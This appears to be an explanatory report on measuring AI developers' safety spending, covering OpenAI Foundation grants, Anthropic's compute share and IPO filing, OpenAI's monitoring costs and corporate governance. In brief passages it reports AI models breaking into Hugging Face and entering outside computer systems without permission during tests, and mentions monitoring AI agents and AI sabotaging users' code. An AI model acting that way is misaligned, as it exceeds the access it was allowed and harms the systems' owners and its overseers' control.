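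A share also doesn't show the size of the budget. A start-up that spends 20% of $50 million on safety has $10 million for it, while a large company that spends 1% of $20 billion has $200 million. A rater should publish both the share and the amount, because the share gives some indication of priorities and the amount is a better guide to what the teams can do. It also matters what the share is a percentage of. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, for example, applied to the compute it had secured by then, not to its budget.

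The share can even rise while safety work shrinks. If the developer in the table cut its total spending from $10 billion to $6 billion and its spending on safety teams from $300 million to $240 million, the teams' share would rise from 3% to 4%, although their funding had fallen by a fifth. A rater who looked only at the share would give the developer a higher rating after these cuts.

Starvation could take a different form in AI companies. If raters counted researchers' pay and experiments but not the engineers who maintain the tools for those experiments, developers would have a reason to neglect those tools. Spending is also an input, so it doesn't measure whether the work succeeded. A developer could spend $200 million on a method for detecting deception that stops working on its next model. The spending might still have been reasonable, since research often fails, but it wouldn't have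 made that model safer.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls a leading AI developer, so outsiders can apply these methods to real figures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring, which its board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit took its present name, kept control of the company and received shares then worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company's value rose far enough. The stake was 26%, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

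At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth about $140.2 billion and its right to more shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, but because this wealth isn't cash, it would have to sell shares, borrow or receive money from the company to pay for large grants. All three would be harder if OpenAI got into trouble.

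The Foundation's Form 990 for 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, reports total spending of $7,775,308, of which $7,672,066 went to programs. The program expense ratio is 98.7%, mainly because the nonprofit did little except make grants. It had one employee, and $7.6 million of its spending was grants. A donor who relied on the ratio would think the charity close to perfect.

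Its safety share was much lower. Observer identifies two safety grants from that year: $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Together they come to about a quarter of the grants. The share could be higher, because the return mentions other support for safety research without giving amounts beside it.

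In 2025 the Foundation's grants rose to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that $40.5 million was for 208 community organisations, for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. If all of that counts towards the 2025 total, only about half a million dollars was left for everything else, including research on AI safety. The safety share would then have fallen from about 25% to around 1% while total giving rose fivefold. The program expense ratio would barely change, because grants for job training and safety research both count as program spending.

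**What the Foundation has promised.** The pledges are far larger than the grants it has made so far.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Amount for making AI models safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, no end date | Health and AI resilience | Not stated |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | Health, AI resilience, jobs and communities | Not stated |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million, in grants it was finalising | AI resilience | Not stated; one of four areas |
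| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community, arts and journalism groups | None apparent |

These amounts overlap, so a rater shouldn't add them up. "AI resilience" is much broader than safety work at a developer. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and leads the program, divides it into defences against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If the $130 million were split evenly among these four areas, about $33 million would go to model safety. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend the model safety money on independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Testers who accept it will be taking money from the owner of a company whose models they may have to judge.

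At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has promised. The promise has no deadline, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out, so it is weak evidence of commitment until the payments appear. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. On $167 billion that would be more than $8 billion, but the Foundation's 2024 return classes it as a public charity, and the rule doesn't apply to public charities.

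Checking the pledges will be slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return in November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. On that schedule, the public would first see a return covering the 2026 grants in late 2027. A rater would also have to separate the Foundation's gifts from the company's. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* attributes that contribution to OpenAI and doesn't mention the Foundation, so the contribution may never appear on the charity's return.

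Until 2018 OpenAI's nonprofit ran the lab, and its public Form 990 covered the cost of the research. The nonprofit's expenses then fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, as the work moved into the new subsidiary. The research grew enormously after that, but the Form 990 no longer covered its cost.

The 2024 return still describes some of the company's work as the charity's achievements. It lists the video model Sora, a free version of a reasoning model, research on teaching models written safety rules, and two papers on testing models by attacking them. The program expenses reported alongside are almost entirely grants, so the return shows that OpenAI did safety research in 2024 but not how much it spent on it. The balance sheet doesn't show this either, since it lists only $14.7 million of assets and no investments.

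Charity Navigator's method doesn't measure funding for safety work. Its entry *Openai Inc* gives the nonprofit full marks for items such as its records policy and zero for not posting its tax form on its website. The entry also carries a "Proceed with Caution" alert about a California investigation into OpenAI's restructuring, and links to news of lawsuits over deaths allegedly connected to ChatGPT. A donor can learn more about the company from the alert than from the accountability scores, but the alert doesn't cover safety funding either.

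Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms don't capture OpenAI's activities well. In his view, whether the company's products serve humanity matters as much as what happens to the wealth they create. The OpenAI Foundation's largest effect on safety may come from its control of the company. The Foundation says its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. If the committee delayed a model for three months of extra testing, the company could lose more revenue than the Foundation has ever given away, but the Foundation's program expense ratio would not change. The ratio would also stay the same if the company halved its safety budget.

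## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

The best public figure for safety spending at an AI developer covers only one week. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July. At the company's rate of spending last summer, that share was probably worth $300 million to $420 million a quarter, excluding salaries. OpenAI has given a cost for one safety measure. For other developers, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of papers, grants and partial answers to a survey.

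### Anthropic's 6%

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that leading developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

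Infobae reports that the safety work in the estimate includes alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company therefore calls its figures conservative.

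Anthropic also said that safety accounted for 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI. Some press reports misstated this. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which misstates both what the percentages are shares of and what the compute was used for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the figure correctly.

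The two percentages also limit how much of that week's research compute AI could have directed. If AI-driven research had used more than half of the total, its safety projects alone would have exceeded the 6% that went to all safety work. If it used a quarter, its safety projects made up three of those six percentage points, and safety's share of the remaining research was 4%. Safety therefore had a larger share of AI-run research than of human-run research.

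One week is a small sample, and safety's share of research compute can change a lot while the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute a week, including 6 for safety and 50 for one large training run. When the run ends, the developer uses those 50 units to serve customers instead. Safety's share doubles to 12%, although the safety teams have the same amount of compute as before. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down. It plans to publish them regularly, which should eventually show whether July was typical.

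### What the share is worth in dollars

*Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 6% applies only to the part of this spending that went to research, so converting it into dollars requires assuming how large that part was.

| Research's share of all compute | Safety compute in the quarter | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute as a share of revenue |
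|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $180 million | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | $300 million | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 70% | $420 million | 4.2% | 2.5% |

The lower two rows are more plausible. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research made up about 60% of the combined amount. Tom's Hardware also concluded from the S-1 that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. At 60%, safety compute would be worth $360 million a quarter, or about $28 million in the week that Anthropic sampled.

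These conversions assume that the July week was typical and that an hour of computing costs the same whichever team uses it. If safety researchers got mostly older chips, the true cost would be lower. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The same percentages would give only about $320 million for those six months. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, safety's share of compute spending could halve over a year while the amount spent on safety doubled.

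Salaries are an additional expense. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it gave no safety headcount when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. To use two invented numbers, if 500 people worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, they would add $125 million a quarter, so staff could be a large part of the total.

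A developer can also give up revenue for safety, which spending figures don't include. In October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record with a list of commercially costly decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes very strict filtering of biology requests, the delay of the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. These decisions are useful evidence of commitment, but pricing them would require estimating sales that never happened.

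### OpenAI's monitoring bill

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system for monitoring its riskiest work, a month after its models broke into the code-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% because the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI's means that if a training run costs $100 million, monitoring it costs about another $20 million. Monitoring's share of all compute depends on how much work the system covers. Monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or 17%, if it covered all the work, and about 2% if it covered a tenth.

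OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). Even at the lower figure, monitoring $5 billion of that would cost $1 billion a year.

Monitoring can also stop a current model from causing harm, while research might make the next model less inclined to try. A rater who combined spending on the two would miss a developer that paid for one by cutting the other. Anthropic has monitoring costs too, since it screens every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform. Infobae's examples of what Anthropic counted don't include this screening, so the 6% may leave it out.

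OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The 20% doesn't include the lost time, which could easily have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did.

### The 20% pledge of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

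Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders had no usage records to check this against, but Leike's complaint is consistent with the sources' account.

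The wording would have made the promise hard to check even with good records. "Secured" could have meant only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. OpenAI didn't publish the total. It also set no schedule, so it could have kept the promise by providing 5% each year or almost everything in the last year. Once the team was gone, it was also unclear whether alignment work elsewhere in the company would count.

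The promise also shrank relative to the company, because OpenAI had fixed the amount in 2023. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, the team would get 20 units every year under the most generous reading.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute | Promised to superalignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% |
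| Second | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Third | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't formally missed its deadline. It may already have used that much compute on alignment, since the amount is small next to what it buys today, but outsiders can't tell. It would have been much easier to hold OpenAI to a promise of a specific number of chip-hours each year for a defined kind of work.

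### Counting papers

Outsiders often count publications when they don't have budget figures. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classed each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's publications that were about safety changed up to 2025.

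OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's had fallen steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety was mostly a product of 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. The data are too weak to support that conclusion because the samples are small and the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do.

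Readers of Finke's study found more serious problems. The study missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Leading developers also rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their models, so the total used to calculate safety's share leaves out most of the work that safety competes with. This makes the share look too large. Google DeepMind's many papers on other sciences lower its safety share, even though they take nothing from its safety teams.

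A count doesn't need the missing total, but it can give a different impression. The Future of Life Institute counted more safety publications from Anthropic than from any other company between 2023 and May 2026. Both results can be right, because a company can publish more safety papers every year and its share will still fall if its product announcements grow faster. Neither measure would include OpenAI's monitoring system, which could cost more than hundreds of papers.

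### Staff, grants and the other developers

The table lists the evidence for each developer. Its information on publications, survey answers and support for outside researchers comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Developer | Evidence on safety spending | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of research compute in one week | Staff costs, and the amount of work with equal benefits for safety and capability |
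| OpenAI | About 20% added to the compute cost of monitored work | How much work it monitors, and what it spends on safety research |
| Google DeepMind | 40 publications; $5 million to $15 million a year for outside researchers | Internal budget; it left the survey question on safety teams blank |
| Meta | 9 publications; named teams | Number of staff, and their compute |
| Z.ai | "10+" staff on product safety | Longer-term research |
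| Alibaba Cloud | 4 publications | Staff; it didn't answer the survey |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | No publications counted | Staff; none of them answered the survey |

Even if Google DeepMind or Meta published a percentage for safety, it would be hard to convert into an amount. Epoch AI can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses, so its estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). If DeepMind announced that 6% of its compute went to safety, that could mean 60,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents.

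Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI calculated from these that research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. Epoch AI's breakdown has no category for safety, but it does show the difference in scale between developers. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in those six months, so matching Anthropic's 6% would have meant spending $11 million on safety.

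Almost everyone can understand headcount, and it covers work that depends more on people's thinking than on computing power. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which a rater could search for safety roles, but a posting shows only that a company wants to hire someone. Headcount is also becoming a worse guide to how much research gets done. Anthropic has nearly six AI agents working on its main research platform for every employee.

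Grants to outside researchers are easier to confirm, because the recipients can say whether the money arrived. They are also small enough that a developer could double them and barely change its total safety spending. OpenAI launched a programme for superalignment research in December 2023 with $10 million, probably less than 1% of what Anthropic's safety compute would cost over a year at the third-quarter rate.

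Gifts of shares are much larger. Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz. If that means 5% of the whole company, the gift would be worth about $59 billion at the lowest recent estimate of Anthropic's market value. But "public benefit" covers much more than AI safety, and the fund, like the OpenAI Foundation, would have to turn shares into cash before it could pay for much research.

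### Where safety work ends

Like training a model to refuse dangerous requests, some other safety work also makes the product better. A model trained to find mistakes in code written by other models could catch an AI system that was sabotaging its user's software. The developer could also use its assessments to train a model to program better, which might well earn the company more money than the safety benefit is worth to it. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, can reveal a danger and also show engineers which skills the model still lacks.

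Anthropic's rule for such cases lowers its safety share by an unknown amount. Reporting this work separately would let readers choose whether to count it.

Other researchers have tried to draw the line in order to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit, since companies would have a reason to relabel it. The simplest rule, counting everything a company does as capability work, would be nearly impossible to game, but a developer that hit its limit couldn't spend its remaining compute on safety. They therefore propose an exemption for "narrow safety activities", which they would consider dropping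 if it proved too hard to police.

A rating of safety spending should likewise lean against counting doubtful work as safety, because developers would again gain by calling their work safety. But it couldn't drop the safety category, which is what it measures. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but a rating that did the same would leave out some valuable safety research.

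A rater also cannot assume that everything outside capability research is safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a company might disclose during a slowdown, with 20% of its compute going to capability research and 51% to serving customers. The remaining 29% could include a lot of safety work or very little.

Some critics reject the whole category of company safety work. One commenter on Finke's study argued that nothing the companies call safety work could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because campaigners could more easily get the companies shut down. A safety share would not be useful to someone who believes this, however carefully the company measured it.

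### Why safety research may need less compute

Many safety experiments need far less compute than training a leading model from scratch because they start with an existing model. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude ran a safety research project by themselves. They proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings over a total of 800 hours. They closed 97% of the performance gap they had been asked to close, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. The compute cost about $18,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. With $300 million a quarter, Anthropic could pay for more than 16,000 projects of that size.

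Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, so a 6% share of compute doesn't mean that safety gets only 6% of the company's attention. This is reasonable, but also convenient for a company reporting a low number. Leike's team at OpenAI ran short of compute despite a public promise, and some safety questions need a lot of it. For instance, to find out whether a new training method keeps a large model honest, researchers may have to repeat much of the model's training.

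There is no agreed standard for how much AI developers should spend on safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers wrote in *Science* that developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The share of compute that Anthropic devotes to safety is far below that, but safety could make up a larger share of its whole research budget, depending on how many of its staff work on it.

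The argument that safety research needs little compute is also getting weaker as AI does more of the research. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March. "Leading" means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. A project that used to need two researchers for a week now needs chips instead, so a safety team short of chips will fall behind colleagues who have plenty, even if its researchers are excellent.

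## What can an outsider not see in a developer's finances?

What an outsider can learn about a developer's finances depends mostly on who owns the developer. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, only Anthropic had published accounts covering its whole business and no other by early December 2026. None of the four has published a safety budget, and none of the main American and European rules on AI requires one.

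### What each type of owner publishes

| Developer | Accounts an outsider can read | Main gaps, besides safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (private) | None for the company, only the tax return of the charity that controls it | Revenue, losses, cash and contracts, except where OpenAI or the press reveals them |
| Anthropic until 26 October 2026 (private) | None | The same |
| Anthropic since then (listed in November) | Audited yearly accounts and quarterly updates | How it divides compute between teams |
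| Google DeepMind (unit of Alphabet) | Alphabet's accounts, and those of DeepMind's British company | The unit's total costs and compute |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | SpaceX's accounts | What xAI's own models cost and earn |

OpenAI sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. By the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it wouldn't go ahead with a listing amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A company can keep such a draft secret until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares, so outsiders can't learn anything from OpenAI's draft yet.

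Outsiders can sometimes estimate a developer's losses from a partner's accounts. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so OpenAI had probably lost more than $11 billion in three months. This helps outsiders judge how much money OpenAI needs, but it doesn't show what OpenAI spends the money on.

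Alphabet reports its advertising and cloud businesses separately, but it puts much of the cost of developing its general AI models into a category called "Alphabet-level activities", together with corporate costs such as some legal fines. DeepMind's British company must publish accounts, but its income comes from other parts of Alphabet, which pay it for research. Those payments roughly tripled in 2020, and the company went from a loss of £477 million in 2019 to a profit of £44 million. Because Alphabet decides how much to pay, that profit is a poor measure of the company's financial capacity.

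xAI's results are hard to interpret because SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would be $37 billion a year. Someone who saw SpaceX's AI revenue jump might conclude that xAI's models were selling well and that xAI could afford more safety work, when the money came from a rival that will soon be able to cancel with 90 days' notice.

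### What Anthropic's S-1 revealed

Before the S-1, even professional analysts had to guess at basic facts about Anthropic. In June, the research company PitchBook (2026) scored its governance at 8.0 but said the score could range from 5.5 to 8.5 once the filing appeared. PitchBook didn't know whether the founders would control the votes or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, would keep its role. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that, as late as 6 September, no public document contained audited figures for Anthropic's growth or profit margin. In May, the company had released an annualised revenue figure of $47 billion, but revenue alone is weak evidence of financial capacity.

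The S-1 and its 2 November amendment filled many of these gaps. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, down from $5.2 billion in the same months of 2025.

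Anthropic disclosed some of the most useful figures late. The National Law Review compared versions of its filing and found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public S-1. Anthropic filled in the total, $895.4 billion, in the November amendment, only 17 days before its shares began trading.

The same amendment contained third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. SEC rules made this update hard to avoid, because the June accounts would generally have become too old to use on 13 November. Without that rule, Anthropic could have listed with a profit in its latest reported quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a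 $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme.

Even accurate figures went out of date quickly. In the September draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic had promised Microsoft at least $31.4 billion and SpaceX's AI business up to $84.5 billion. According to The Indian Express, the amounts in the public filing in late October were $44.9 billion and $120.5 billion, both up 43%. A rater who used the September figures would have underestimated what Anthropic owes.

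### What the S-1 left out

Anthropic didn't state how much it spends on safety research. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in the September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Neither Mowshowitz's close reading of the public S-1 nor CNN Chile's account of the November amendment mentions a safety budget. The only figure was the 6% of research compute that Anthropic had published separately in September.

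The statement about limited funds may be useful to a rater. Anthropic told investors, in a document that carries legal liability for false statements, that safety competes with model development for compute, money and people. A company that expects such competition ought to have some process for dividing these resources, and a rater could ask to see it. The statement about unclear returns also matters, because a manager who has to make cuts will usually find it easier to cut work that can't be shown to pay for itself.

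The filing does contain some evidence of what safety costs in lost time and sales:

- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.
- It suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models entered outside computer systems without permission.
- It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

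The last item comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. If July's 6% was typical, Anthropic's safety compute over the same nine months was probably worth less than half of that. Stricter enforcement could therefore cost the company more than its safety experiments do, and that cost would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic kept earning money from these customers while it investigated them, so the figure indicates what enforcement could cost rather than what the company has already given up.

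Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about threats to their money, and long lists of warnings also help protect companies from lawsuits, so the page count doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on preventing harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. A safety budget would belong in that second prospectus.

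### How a $693 million loss became $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than 100 times its operating loss. Most of the difference came from one accounting charge.

| Item, first half of 2026 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
| Everything else, net | About $7.6 billion |
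| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion through convertible notes, which they can exchange for 100 million shares, worth $100 each when the loan is made. If the share price rises to $300, the notes are worth $30 billion. The company now owes something worth $20 billion more, so under the accounting method Anthropic used, it records a $20 billion loss. But no cash has left the company. When the investors convert, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

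The charge grows as investors become more optimistic, so it can make changes in net loss misleading. Anthropic's net loss fell from $66.3 billion in the second quarter to $23.3 billion in the third, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Over the same period, it went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Someone who rated capacity by net loss would have raised Anthropic's score even though its operating results had worsened.

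The "everything else" in the table was probably mostly paper losses on financing deals with partners. CNN Chile reports $10.4 billion in other losses over nine months, mainly from recognising the assets and liabilities in such deals.

Cash is a better guide than losses. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the half-year when it lost $80.7 billion. By the end of June, the company had used less than $10 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding five years earlier.

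Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit that leaves out costs such as pay in shares. On that measure, it made $4.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 instead of losing $1.26 billion. The adjusted figure is closer to the cash available this year, since issuing shares to staff uses no cash. But in a bad year, staff may want cash instead of shares that are losing value, and a safety team is as likely as any other to lose people over this. A rater interested in bad years should probably count most of that pay as a real cost.

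### Who decides what Anthropic spends

The S-1 also settled most of the questions about control that PitchBook had raised in June. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. This arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

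The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a special share, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It picks three of them by itself, but its nominee for the fourth seat needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are expected to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

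The Trust can't fill the deciding seat with someone the founders reject. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects it to work as a good governance body, not as an AI safety body.

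For a rating of commitment, this structure is good protection against pressure from outside shareholders. If they demanded that Anthropic cut safety research to raise profits, the founders could refuse. Anthropic warned investors that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure protects much less against the founders changing their minds, because public shareholders couldn't stop them from cutting the same research.

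Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps only a little. Shareholders with enough stock can sue if the directors ignore the company's public purpose or the people the company affects, but members of the public can't, and the purpose doesn't specify an amount of safety work. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Head Topics, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

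Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A rater would want to know whether the committee approves a safety budget and whether managers need its consent to cut one. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models and to keep investing in safety research, but he didn't promise a specific amount.

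### Why private funding is hard to rate

Private developers raise much of their money under agreements that outsiders never see, whereas analysts can usually look up the terms of a bank loan to a listed company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), neither Anthropic's agreement with its investors nor the document governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust was public in early October 2026. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain matters listed in a secret agreement needed approval from either 61% of directors or the director elected by investors. Those matters might have included the annual budget or had nothing to do with spending, so a rater couldn't have told whether investors had a veto over safety funding.

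Investments from suppliers also make a developer's finances hard for outsiders to judge. Suppose a chip company invests $5 billion in a developer, which then spends the $5 billion on the company's chips. The developer has announced a large fundraising round and the chip company has announced a large sale, but neither has more cash than when it started. An outsider who saw only the investment would think the developer could spend the $5 billion on anything, including safety researchers. Whether it could depends on what it promised the chip company in return, and those terms are often confidential.

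Anthropic raised $26 billion in this way alongside its listing, from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or sell computing capacity. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its contracts and leases in the year after September 2026. The $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of those payments, though some of them go to other suppliers.

Some suppliers are also customers. Two businesses account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If so, a dispute over a computing contract could also cost Anthropic an important customer, though a rater would normally treat revenue and supply as separate risks.

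The backers' own accounts don't offer an independent check. Roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* report that Augment cited in June. A rater who used those profits to judge the backers' strength would partly be relying on Anthropic's own valuation. Augment also reports that Amazon had committed up to $33 billion, some of which it would pay only if Anthropic met certain milestones. Only the money Amazon has already paid adds to Anthropic's capacity.

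A developer that loses money also depends on its next fundraising. If it has $24 billion and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, its money will last a year, but managers would have to start cutting well before then if investors lost interest. Investors can change their minds quickly. CNA reports that some lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an event in the autumn. The market value was back to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading, though the company's finances hadn't changed nearly that much. A rating that relied on a developer's ability to sell more shares could be out of date within weeks.

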